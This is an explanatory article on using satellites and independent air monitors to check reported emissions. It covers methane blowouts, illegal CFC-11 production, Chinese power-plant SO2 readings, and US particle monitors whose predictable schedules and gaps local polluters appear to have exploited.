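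The IEA estimates that oil, gas and coal operations release 124 million tonnes of methane a year, and in 2026 it saw no sign of a fall. GHGSat has traced 8.3 million tonnes to more than 3,000 named sites. Even if all of that came from a single year, it would be less than 7% of the annual total. Almost all fossil methane emissions are therefore still known only as estimates for a region or an industry, not attributed to particular operators.

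### Two blowouts

A single accident makes the comparison simpler because it has one source and one operator. On 15 February 2018, a gas well owned by XTO Energy, an ExxonMobil subsidiary, blew out in Belmont County, Ohio, and released gas for 20 days. The accident was public from the start, but no one had published a measurement of the methane. In *Satellite observations reveal extreme methane leakage from a natural gas well blowout*, Pandey, Gautam, Houweling and colleagues (2019) found the plume in TROPOMI's data and estimated that the well had emitted 120 ± 32 tonnes of methane an hour.

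If that rate held throughout, the well released about 58,000 tonnes of methane, about a quarter of the annual oil and gas methane emissions that Ohio reported. That is a large assumption, since a blowout can weaken or strengthen from day to day. ExxonMobil told *The New York Times* that its own scientists had calculated a lower figure from pressure readings and images of the well, and that it would discuss the difference with the researchers. The main fault lay in the accounting, because inventories are built around normal operations and seldom include accidents. This one well could therefore add a quarter to a state's oil and gas methane emissions without anyone falsifying a figure.

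The dispute over a well in Kazakhstan was much sharper. In June 2023 an exploration well in the Karaturun East field caught fire during drilling, and the operator, Buzachi Neft, did not seal it until late December. Guanter, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Multisatellite Data Depicts a Record-Breaking Methane Leak from a Well Blowout*, combined observations from several satellites and estimated that 131,000 ± 34,000 tonnes of methane escaped over 205 days. The leak averaged about 27 tonnes an hour, less than a quarter of the rate in Ohio, but lasted ten times as long.

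Buzachi Neft denied to the BBC that a substantial amount of methane had leaked. It said that the well contained very little gas, that any methane would have burned as it came out, and that the cloud visible from space was water vapour. None of this fits the measurements well. Methane and water vapour leave different patterns in the spectrum, and instruments of different designs repeatedly detected methane over the site. Some of the gas did burn, but burned methane no longer absorbs light as methane, so the satellites measured only the methane that remained unburned.

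The company's account was therefore almost certainly wrong, and by a very large amount. It is harder to say whether the company was dishonest. The fire was impossible to hide, and a company without its own measurements might have believed what it told the BBC. A second channel works best in cases like Kazakhstan and Ohio, where the release was enormous, nothing comparable was nearby, and the operator had no control over the satellites.

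### A banned gas that declined too slowly

The best evidence of deliberate concealment comes from ground-based measurements of a different gas, CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys ozone, so an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to end production by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, which remains in the atmosphere for about 50 years.

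Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of such a gas without knowing where any of it comes from:

E = ΔB + B / τ

E is annual emissions, B is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, ΔB is the change in that amount over a year, and τ is the gas's lifetime in years. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and the lifetime is 50 years. Natural processes then destroy 100,000 tonnes a year. If the amount in the atmosphere falls by 50,000 tonnes in a year, the world must have emitted the other 50,000. If it falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes.

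Montzka, Dutton, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, applied this reasoning to measurements from remote air stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then declined about half as fast. A simple model implied that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could also slow the decline, but more detailed models suggested that these changes could not explain the whole rise, though the true rise might be as little as half the simple model's estimate. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

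Finding the source required stations closer to it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues (2019) used records from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jump when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. By tracing the air backwards, they estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The origin of the rest remained unknown because much of the world lies out of range of any suitable station.

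Demolition crews can release a lot of old gas when they break up foam, so a rise in emissions does not by itself prove new production. But in *Blowing It* (2018), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam makers in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government responded with nationwide inspections. Park, Western, Saito and colleagues (2021) later found, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, that the region's emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level by 2019, and leaks from old foam would not explain a drop that coincided with the inspections.

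Concealment is the best explanation for the CFC-11 emissions, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for methane. New CFC-11 was illegal, apart from minor exemptions, so a large unexplained source was very unlikely to be an innocent error in an emission factor. The investigators also had admissions from the people using it. The atmospheric measurements established how much gas there was and roughly where it came from, but they did not identify any individual factory. They also do not show that the national government knew, since a factory making a banned chemical has strong reason to hide it from its own regulator.

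The evidence on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is more ambiguous. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, and factories can destroy it instead of releasing it. China and India, the main producers, had reported programmes that should have cut global emissions by almost 90% between 2015 and 2017. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say, Mühle and colleagues, 2020) found that emissions instead reached a record 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018. It proposed that factories had destroyed less of the gas than reported, or that someone was making HCFC-22 without declaring it. The first would mean false reports or failed equipment, and the second would mean a source missing from the reports. Measurements of HFC-23 in the global atmosphere cannot distinguish between these explanations.

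## Have satellites exposed false pollution readings from power plants?

Satellite data have cast doubt on some power plants' readings, but have not proved that any particular plant falsified them. The best evidence concerns sulphur dioxide (SO2) from Chinese coal plants in 2014, when the government lowered the legal limits.

Bad emission factors could explain much of the gap between reported and measured methane, but not a low reading from a stack monitor, which measures the pollutant directly. If a plant's readings fall sharply but the SO2 in the air above it does not, there are fewer innocent explanations, though some remain.

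### China's new sulphur limits

From the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to put hourly stack readings online. Existing coal plants had until 1 July 2014 to meet new limits on SO2 concentrations in their stack gas. Across most of the country, the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre. In the "key regions" around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, which were more populous and more polluted, it fell to 50.

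Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared stack readings with satellite data before and after the deadline. The stack readings covered 256 coal plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai from November 2013 to July 2016. The satellite data came from the Ozone Monitoring Instrument (OMI) on NASA's Aura satellite, which measures the SO2 column. For each plant, they averaged every cell of the satellite map that lay at least partly within 35 km.

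A circle that size can contain many other sources of SO2. Vehicles are not among them, which is one reason Valerie Karplus gives in Stauffer's *Tracking emissions in China* for choosing SO2. Other power plants are a bigger problem, so the researchers kept only plants that had at least half the generating capacity in their circle. Few plants are that isolated, and the comparison uses 35 of them.

The researchers then fitted the same equation separately to the stack readings and the satellite readings:

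ln E = αP + γ + θ + βX + ε

E is the reading for one plant in one month. P is 0 before July 2014 and 1 from then on, so α is the change associated with the deadline. γ is the plant's own average for that calendar year, and θ is the normal effect of the time of year. X, which appears only in the satellite version, covers the weather and the number of missing observations. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

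Each plant has a separate average for each calendar year, so α depends on how the second half of 2014 differed from the first, beyond the usual seasonal difference. That seasonal difference is estimated mostly from 2015, the only other complete calendar year in the data.

The results are in log points, meaning the natural logarithm of the later level minus that of the earlier one. Log points measure proportional change, so they can be used to compare instruments that use different units. A change of α log points is a percentage change of 100 × (e^α − 1), so −0.325 log points is a fall of 28%. Small changes are nearly the same in log points and percentages, but a change of −0.509 log points is a fall of 40%, not 51%.

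Stack readings at all 256 plants fell by 0.139 log points, or 13%. At the 35 isolated plants they fell by 0.368 and satellite readings by 0.183, so both channels recorded an improvement. Splitting those plants by the limit they faced gives a very different picture (the ± figures are standard errors):

| Limit after July 2014 | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings | Satellite ÷ stack |
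|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg/m³ | −0.325 ± 0.070 | −0.208 ± 0.074 | 0.64 |
| 50 mg/m³ | −0.509 ± 0.239 | +0.004 ± 0.100 | About zero |

Where the limits were milder, satellite readings fell about two-thirds as much as stack readings. A smaller fall is expected because some of the SO2 in each circle comes from other sources. If a plant supplies 60% of the SO2 and cuts its emissions by 28%, the total falls by about 17%. The data support this explanation, because when Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the capacity in their circle, stack and satellite readings in the milder regions both fell by about 0.27.

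Plants in the regions with the strictest limits reported the largest improvement, but the satellite recorded none there. These plants were just as isolated as those in the milder regions. Each accounted for an average of 81% of the capacity in its circle, compared with 82% in the milder regions. Extra pollution from neighbouring power plants is therefore unlikely to have hidden the improvement.

### How strong is the discrepancy?

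Stack readings in the strict regions fell by a statistically significant amount, while the change in satellite readings there was not statistically significant. This difference in significance alone does not show that the two disagree, because both estimates are imprecise. A better test is to compare the actual satellite readings with those expected if the stack readings were right.

The milder regions supply the ratio for the prediction:

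predicted satellite change = 0.64 × (−0.509) = −0.326

discrepancy = 0.004 − (−0.326) = 0.330

standard error = √(0.100² + (0.64 × 0.239)²) = 0.183

The discrepancy is about 1.8 standard errors (0.330/0.183). If plants reported their stack readings honestly, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally look for less than 5%, which requires about two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

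That calculation treats the ratio of 0.64 as exact, but the ratio comes from two uncertain estimates and has a standard error of about 0.27. Allowing for this reduces the discrepancy to about 1.45 standard errors. The calculation also assumes that errors in the stack and satellite estimates are independent. If real changes in a plant's output pushed both readings up or down together, the errors would partly cancel and the evidence would be stronger than a discrepancy of 1.8 standard errors.

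The strict regions also contribute very little data. Their estimates use 190 monthly observations, or about seven plants if each has the average number of observations for the whole sample. Standard errors calculated from so few plants tend to be too small. Even if the standard error is accurate, the satellite estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.20. At a ratio of 0.64, a satellite change of −0.19 would correspond to a real fall in emissions of about 26%. These plants may therefore have cut emissions almost as much as those in the milder regions and still exaggerated their cuts.

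Results for the largest plants (above 1,000 megawatts) add almost no new evidence, because these plants account for 146 of the same 190 observations. In the strict regions, their stack readings changed by −0.536 and the satellite readings by +0.016, which is consistent with the full-sample result.

Karplus and colleagues also ran a placebo test, treating July 2015 as the deadline. No limit changed then, so a large effect would suggest that the method produces spurious effects. Across the 35 isolated plants, stack readings rose by 0.107 ± 0.082 and satellite readings fell by 0.129 ± 0.154. The stack result is reassuring, since the real deadline had produced a large fall in stack readings.

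The paper calls the satellite change at the placebo deadline very small, but it is 70% as large as the satellite change at the real deadline. It is statistically insignificant mainly because its standard error is large, so the test could easily have missed a false effect as big as the real one.

### Could the stack readings be honest?

The researchers found no evidence that increased pollution from other factories near the strict-region plants cancelled out a real improvement after July 2014. Stack readings from industrial firms within 35 km of each power plant did not change significantly, and in the key regions they fell slightly. Excluding the winter months, when heating boilers run, did not change the main result either.

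The check on neighbouring firms relies on the same kind of self-reported data as the suspect readings. Still, the July 2014 deadline applied only to power plants, so their neighbours had no new reason to misreport.

A more serious alternative explanation is that plants moved output to boilers without monitors. Suppose a plant's monitored boiler emits 100 kilograms of SO2 an hour, while an old, unmonitored boiler emits 50 and produces a quarter as much power. The plant cuts the SO2 concentration in the monitored stack by 40% and moves a quarter of that boiler's output to the old one. The monitored boiler then emits 45 kilograms an hour, while the old boiler doubles its output and emits 100. Total emissions fall only from 150 to 145, even though every stack reading is accurate.

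If managers did this to improve their readings, it would be gaming without tampering. Karplus and colleagues say their results fit this explanation as well as they fit falsification, and they recommend that officials require monitors on every working boiler. The satellite cannot distinguish the two because both boilers are inside the same circle. Its data would still have been useful to the regulator, since people near the plant were breathing nearly as much SO2 as before.

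The monitors also recorded the concentration of SO2, not the amount. A plant could honestly report a lower concentration while emitting as much sulphur as before, if it burned more coal. The researchers argue that concentration is a good proxy for the amount once they control for each plant's circumstances, but their conclusion could still be wrong if output rose halfway through 2014 in the strict regions only.

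Some further evidence suggests misreporting. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that could not meet the new standard had a reason to cheat. The researchers also looked at gaps in plants' data, averaging 19 days, during which the plants said their pollution controls were not working properly. Readings after these gaps were similar to those before in the milder regions, but reported compliance improved substantially in the strict regions. Adjusted monitors could explain the improvement, but so could repaired pollution controls.

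Other figures make wholesale forgery unlikely. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100% to about 50% when the new standard took effect. The average reading there after the deadline was 65 milligrams per cubic metre, well above the limit of 50. Managers free to invent readings would hardly have reported so many violations. Any falsification must have been partial, either because only some plants did it or because those that did couldn't or didn't hide all their violations.

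In an interview published alongside Stauffer's article, Karplus called the evidence suggestive and said of the firms' conduct that "it's hard to know". Inspectors on site can find out more, as in 2021, when they caught steel mills in the city of Tangshan falsifying records.

### Scrubbers that did not run

An earlier discrepancy in China's sulphur figures was larger and had more to do with equipment than with monitors. From the mid-2000s, the government required coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove SO2 from the exhaust. A plant could satisfy the rule by installing a scrubber, then save on running costs by leaving it off.

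In *Satellite measurements oversee China's sulfur dioxide emission reductions from coal-fired power plants*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used OMI to estimate the mass of SO2 around 26 isolated plants. They subtracted the local background from the SO2 map near each plant, then fitted a bell-shaped surface to the remainder. They first tested the method on the period before the scrubbers were working, when nobody disputed that the plants were emitting most of their sulphur. The satellite estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with bottom-up estimates, so changes in the satellite figure should be a good guide to changes in emissions.

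Scrubbers took an average of about two years after installation to start working effectively, and none at these plants did so before 2008. Once they were working, the satellite data implied that they removed 56.0% of the SO2, compared with the official figure of 74.6%. By the satellite figure, 44.0% of the SO2 was still reaching the air, 1.7 times the official 25.4%.

This is an error in the removal percentage, the term ER in the EPA's general equation. It shows how an official can get emissions badly wrong by recording what equipment a plant has and assuming that it runs as designed. It doesn't show that anyone forged a stack reading. A new scrubber may be idle because it is broken, because it is unfinished, or because the plant wants to save money. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to weak supervision, which is compatible with all three explanations.

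Satellite data also provide good evidence that scrubbers worked once plants ran them. In 2008, OMI recorded large reductions in SO2 over parts of northern China with many new coal plants, while nitrogen dioxide there hardly changed. The plants were evidently still burning coal, so lower output alone does not explain the drop in SO2.

### The evidence from nitrogen dioxide

So far, newer satellites have not produced stronger evidence of falsification at power plants than the sulphur study did, although they measure nitrogen dioxide in much finer detail than OMI measures SO2.

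Satellite measurements have shown a larger discrepancy at a single plant. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every hour. A single image was too noisy, so they rotated two weeks of images to align their wind directions, then averaged them. They also subtracted the pollution that nearby Memphis had produced before the plant opened.

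The satellite estimate of the plant's NOx emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour after February 2026, roughly 19 times the rate of about 47 implied by its construction permit. A neighbouring power plant could not explain the difference, since its stack monitors recorded only about 20 kilograms an hour.

This was a breach of expectations, however, not a false reading. The permit covered 41 permanent turbines, all with equipment that removes NOx. The company was instead relying on temporary turbines, and by late July 2026 only 14 of the 69 on site had that equipment. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported that the company had installed 59 turbines without securing federal clean air permits. Gauld and colleagues counted the turbines and pollution controls from state records, so the regulator could already see that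 most turbines had none. The satellite added an estimate of how much the turbines emitted.

The same study illustrates why falsified NOx readings would be hard to detect. Before correction, its method underestimated emissions at seven other US power plants by a factor of 1.78, compared with their stack monitors. If a plant emitted 1,000 kilograms an hour and falsely reported 560, the uncorrected satellite estimate would also be about 560 and would appear to confirm a figure that is 44% too low.

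Gauld and colleagues corrected this error by multiplying their estimates by 1.78, which assumes that the stack monitors at the seven plants were accurate. Their conclusion about Southaven holds without this assumption, because even the uncorrected estimate of 489 kilograms an hour was ten times the level in the permit. The assumption would matter much more in a dispute over a reading that was 30% too low. The correction factor also ranged from 1.44 to 1.89 across the plants, so 1.78 could be wrong by about a fifth at any one of them.

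In China, the method could also fail if researchers calibrated the satellite against local stack monitors and most of those read too low. The correction would then be too small, and the satellite data would appear to confirm the false readings. The sulphur studies got around this by calibrating the satellite where plants had less reason to misreport, using regions with milder limits and years before scrubbers were working.

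Some studies combine satellite data and stack readings from the start. *Remotely sensed and surface measurement-derived mass-conserving inversion of daily NOx emissions* (Li, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses both to estimate daily emissions in Shanxi, a major coal province. This may well give better estimates than either source alone. But because the stack readings are an input, agreement between them and the estimates would be poor evidence that the readings weren't falsified.

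Researchers have also used satellite data from 2005 to 2020 to examine whether Chinese coal plants ran their denitration equipment, which removes NOx. They describe a shift from short campaigns aimed at temporary targets to steadier enforcement. This evidence does not establish that plants reported false readings, because a plant that neglects its equipment may still report its emissions truthfully.

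In *Missing or Underrated Super-emitters of Nitrogen Oxides in China Exposed from Space*, Pan, Duan and colleagues mapped NOx emissions across China in cells 1 km wide and found several industrial sites with large emissions that MEIC, a widely used inventory, left out. But researchers compile MEIC, so an omission from it is not a false statement by a company. The version they used also describes 2016, and some of the sites began or stopped emitting between then and 2019.

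How much these sources emit is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that NOx lasts four hours in the air, while published estimates range from less than one hour to about eight. Pan and colleagues repeated it with lifetimes of 1 and 24 hours and found that the sites still stood out from their surroundings, though the estimated emissions changed. Inspectors can therefore use the map to decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for accusing a plant of misstating its emissions by a third. The researchers call for comparisons with stack monitors.

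### When the satellite supports the official figures

A cross-check can also confirm a report. China's government set a goal of cutting national NOx emissions by 10% between 2010 and 2015, and officials had an obvious interest in announcing that they had met it. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016) checked the claim against 11 years of OMI data for 18 heavily polluted areas in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*. Their analysis allowed for the weather, the season and the day of the week, which all affect nitrogen dioxide levels.

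Satellite data showed nitrogen dioxide rising in most areas until about 2011 and then falling strongly through 2015. This agreed well with the official inventories, which ran to 2014, and the 2015 data suggested that the country had done better than its goal. Officials had no control over the satellite, so the agreement is evidence that their inventories were accurate. In the sulphur study, satellite data also supported what the plants reported in regions with milder limits.

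Support for a national total is weak evidence that individual plants reported accurately. Power plants released about a third of China's NOx in 2010. If the plants responsible for a tenth of those power plant emissions had reported only half of what they released, the national total would have been less than 2% too low. No satellite estimate of a country's emissions is accurate enough to detect an error that small.

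Satellite support for reported emissions in one period also does not carry over to the next. Li, Bo and Wang (2019), in *Slowing-down reduction and Possible Reversal Trend of Tropospheric NO2 over China*, found that after 2016 the decline in NO2 slowed sharply or reversed in many provinces, especially the most polluted. Ground monitors recorded similar changes in the winters of 2018 and 2019. The researchers could not trace the cause through the national emission inventory because nobody had updated it since 2015.

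More recent estimates suggest that emissions have been roughly flat. *Deriving regional and point source nitrogen oxides emissions in China from TROPOMI* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts China's human-made NOx emissions at 20.2 million tonnes in 2019 and 18.8 million in 2024, with a peak of 20.7 million in 2023. Its national totals agree closely with those of other inventories and satellite studies, ranging from 11.8% below to 0.8% above them. But each annual estimate has an uncertainty of 27–30%, so an official total could be wrong by a tenth or more and still appear to pass a check against these estimates.

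## What does a second measurement miss, and do polluters exploit the gaps?

A satellite can miss pollution that nobody has tried to hide if the source is too small or stops emitting before the satellite passes over. Polluters who know where or when measurements will fail can also exploit these gaps. The best evidence that some do comes from American air monitors that ran on a published schedule.

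### What satellites miss

Tanager-1 has a 90% chance of detecting a methane source of about 100 kilograms an hour, according to the IEA, though this depends on conditions. Duren and colleagues predict a detection limit of 64 to 126 kilograms an hour over fairly bright ground, with the sun halfway up the sky and a wind of 3 metres per second. They also give the limits for the other instruments below.

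| Instrument | Smallest methane source it can usually detect, kg an hour |
|---|---|
| Imaging spectrometers on aircraft | 5–10 |
| Tanager-1 | About 100 (90% chance) |
| GHGSat | 120 (50% chance); about 180 in independent studies |
| EMIT, PRISMA, EnMAP and Gaofen-5, built mainly for other purposes | About 1,000 (90% chance) |
| TROPOMI | 8,000–50,000 |

TROPOMI's detection limit is so high that researchers left it out of a blind test of methane satellites in 2025. Their equipment could not release methane fast enough for TROPOMI to detect, according to the supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*.

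Suppose one gas field has a single leak of 5,000 kilograms an hour, and another has 100 scattered leaks of 50 kilograms an hour each. Both fields emit the same amount, but an imager with a detection limit of 100 kilograms an hour would find the leak in the first field and nothing in the second. An instrument that measures regional totals could detect similar emissions from both fields, if they stood out from the background, but could not identify which sites were leaking.

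Regulators therefore learn more from the two kinds of instrument together. If a basin emits 15 tonnes an hour and the plumes in the images add up to 5, most of the other 10 probably comes from sources too small or too brief for the imager to detect. Repairing every leak in the images would still leave two-thirds of the emissions. The images are still valuable because they show where to send a repair crew. An aircraft survey of California that Duren and colleagues cite found that less than 0.2% of the state's infrastructure emitted the equivalent of over a third of its methane inventory.

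Whether a satellite detects a leak depends on the leak's timing as well as its size. Tanager-1 passed over the blind test's release site about once a week. If clouds spoil half of those passes, the satellite gets about 26 clear views a year. A leak that is active at random 15% of the time has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of them, while a single 12-hour release has a less than 4% chance. Methane satellites also cannot measure at night, and they usually fail over snow and open water.

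In crowded industrial areas, a satellite may detect pollution without showing which plant emitted it. Only 16% of the Chinese plants in Karplus and colleagues' stack data were isolated enough to compare with satellite readings. That comparison could not have exposed falsified readings from the other 84%.

Carbon dioxide is harder still to measure, because even a large power plant adds little to the amount already in the air. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *Satellites Underestimate Power Plant CO₂ Emissions by 70%, Study Finds* (2025) describes an analysis of 1,060 American plants in which current satellites captured only 29% (±12%) of emissions, mostly from the largest plants. Much of the shortfall comes from smaller plants that the satellites struggle to detect, so the headline doesn't mean that each reading is 70% too low. The researchers could calculate the missing share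 only because American plants have good hourly emissions data. The same calculation would not be possible in a country without them.

### Random and predictable gaps

A gap in monitoring does much more damage if the polluter can predict it. For a monitor that runs on a fraction f of days:

true average − recorded average = (1 − f) × (off-day average − on-day average)

If the monitored days are random and polluters do not know them in advance, pollution will be about the same on monitored and unmonitored days in the long run, so the recorded average will be roughly right, although it is based on less data. If polluters know the dates and cut back on them, the recorded average will be too low, and more years of data on the same schedule will not correct it.

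A predictable monitoring schedule also lowers the chance of catching a single offender. Suppose a plant releases thick smoke on ten days a year and a nearby monitor runs on one day in six. If the monitored days are random, the monitor has an 84% chance of recording at least one release (1 − (5/6)^10). If the plant knows the schedule and can limit its releases to unmonitored days, the chance is zero.

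Many satellites pass at predictable times, so a company could save planned venting for the night. EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, is harder to anticipate because the station passes over any given place at irregular times. Cloud is random over a year, but tomorrow's cloud is fairly predictable from a weather forecast. A company could also try to keep each release below the detection limit. These opportunities are not evidence that methane emitters use them, but *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites studies of other pollution that found emissions rising after sunset.

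Enclosed combustors can also hide flaring from satellites. An ordinary flare burns waste gas in an open flame, which satellites detect by its heat and light. An enclosed combustor burns the gas inside a chamber, so a company that switches to one may appear to have stopped flaring. The usual argument for these devices is that they burn gas more completely and spare the neighbours light and noise, so installing one is not in itself evidence of concealment. The chamber also doesn't hide methane that escapes unburned, because methane satellites detect the gas itself.

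### The sixth day

American monitors for particulate matter, the fine particles that damage lungs and hearts, offer a rare test of whether polluters exploit a predictable gap. Many of these monitors draw air through a filter that a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. The agency let hundreds of sites use the cheaper schedule and published each year's dates in advance.

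A six-day monitoring cycle falls equally often on every day of the week, and no natural or commercial cycle is likely to match it. If the air is regularly cleaner on monitored days, the monitoring is the most plausible reason.

Zou compared the two kinds of day using a NASA satellite that passed over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitors were running. The satellite measures how much sunlight the particles in the air column block, in cells 10 kilometres across. Zou took the readings around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013 and fitted this equation:

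ln A = β × Off + controls + ε

A is the satellite's particle reading. Off is 1 on unmonitored days and 0 on monitored ones, and ε is unexplained variation. The controls account for site, weather, year, month and day of the week.

Particle levels were an estimated 1.6% higher on unmonitored days (β = 0.016), and the result was the same without the controls. Levels on the five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, so the only irregularity in the cycle was a drop on the day the monitors ran.

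The average gap of 1.6% is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but the gap was much larger where a violation was likely. The annual limit for the finest particles was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a county that exceeded it faced stricter rules for its factories and could eventually lose federal highway money. Zou found a gap of over 7% when a county's readings for the previous month had been above 15, and no gap when they had been far below.

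A 7% gap could change whether a county passes. If f is 1/6, the true average would be about 5.8% above the recorded one, so a site that recorded 14.5 would actually average 15.3. This is close to a worst case because it assumes the gap lasts all year and is as large at ground level as in the whole column.

Several checks support Zou's explanation. There was no gap around sites that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which ran on the same dates but were not used to enforce legal limits. Zou also followed 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they were running and disappeared after they closed, although the national calendar still applied. A fault in the satellite data would be unlikely to disappear when a ground monitor closed.

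After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the one day in six when it would have run and changed little on other days. This suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to other days. The monitoring therefore did make the air cleaner, but only on the days the monitor ran.

### Who cleaned up the air?

The satellite measures the air around a monitor, not the smoke from one chimney, so it cannot identify who cut emissions. One factory among many has little reason to cut emissions alone, since the readings depend on all of them. Zou therefore looked at local governments, which share the cost of a violation and can influence everyone at once. On days when they expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy.

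In records from 346 areas between 2004 and 2013, warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Governments choose when to issue warnings, so this is fairly direct evidence that some considered the monitoring schedule. But the excess is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, or roughly one extra warning for every 900 monitored days in a metropolitan area. Even if each extra warning cut pollution by a tenth, the average monitored day would be only about 0.01% cleaner. The extra warnings are therefore useful evidence of motive, but they explain almost none of the 1.6%.

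Most of the reduction more likely came from industry. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have high particle levels, a history of violations, and unusually many jobs in mining or wood products. Wood-product plants use only about 60% of their capacity, so they can easily shift production by a day or two, whereas coal plants often run around the clock. Officials may have asked factories to cut back at critical times, since officials follow local readings closely and most factories have no ready access to the previous month's results. But Zou could not observe any such requests, so the officials' role in industry's cuts is a plausible guess.

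### Monitors that were off on bad days

The local agencies that want to avoid a violation often run the monitors themselves. A monitor that should run continuously is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its samples in any three months, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of its calculations. An agency could therefore lower its recorded average by letting the monitor miss the most polluted days, though doing so deliberately would be tampering.

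*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) opens with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, the closure of lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, later exposed as political revenge, caused days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap since it was installed a decade earlier. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

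A single failure could easily be a coincidence, so Mu and colleagues examined 21 occasions between 2007 and 2014 when the city had issued a pollution alert. Agencies issue these alerts when they forecast bad air. The monitor normally captured data on 88% of days, but on only about 59% of alert days and the days before them.

The researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a pattern. They compared the week around each alert with more distant days. Only 1.4% of the random versions produced a difference as large as the real one.

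They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, about 68 monitors would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers applied stricter statistical checks before treating a monitor as suspicious. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that already violated the standards were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors elsewhere in the same state.

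EPA officials offered the researchers an innocent explanation, that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for coming pollution peaks. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed those peaks, but badly timed maintenance would have the same effect. The link with violations is harder to explain as maintenance. The researchers also could not predict the missing days from weather data, which counts against bad weather disabling the equipment. Whatever the reason, the records understate pollution if monitors miss the worst days.

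### A federal warning, with caveats

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, investigated both problems. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared modelled particle levels around 1,187 sites on days when the monitors were on with days when they were off, from 2014 to 2020. Levels on offline days were about 4% higher at sites scheduled to run daily and 9% higher at those scheduled for every third day. The result was inconclusive for sites scheduled for every sixth day, the schedule that Zou's study focused on.

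These results partly conflict with Zou's, in which the gap for every-third-day monitoring was below 0.3% and statistically insignificant. The two analyses cover different years, and Zou's method is also stronger. The inspectors' calculation had no controls for season or weather, and it included wildfire smoke, which the EPA can exclude when it judges compliance. Their particle data came from a model that combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so the model's errors might differ between days with and without a reading, even if the pollution did not.

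The inspectors also tested sites one by one. Of 423 sites that ran intermittently, 151 (about 36%) had significantly worse air when they were offline, and only 17 had significantly better air. Of 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly worse air offline and 24 had significantly better air, which is no sign of a general pattern. Across both groups, 173 sites had worse air offline, and 31 of them would go from meeting the 2024 particle standard to failing it if the gap were taken into account.

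The report says that the results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site", and it presents strategic timing as a risk rather than a finding. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the report's assertions, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors. Industry representatives had told the agency that rearranging production around the monitors would not be worth the cost, which may be true for a power station but not for a sawmill.

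Despite its objections, the EPA accepted both of the report's recommendations. It agreed to build a tool that screens for suspicious monitors, with a target date of January 2026. It had already stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024, and now gives the dates to state and local agencies and others who need them. Withholding the calendar makes it harder for factories to plan around the monitors, but it does little about local governments, whose warnings are Zou's clearest evidence of strategic timing. Anyone who knows one date on a six-day schedule can also calculate all the others.

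A random schedule would be harder to exploit, but technicians would still need to know when to visit, and local officials could pass the dates on. Running the monitors continuously avoids this problem and has also become cheaper. According to the inspectors, an automatic monitor costs about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that uses filters. The share of fine-particle sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

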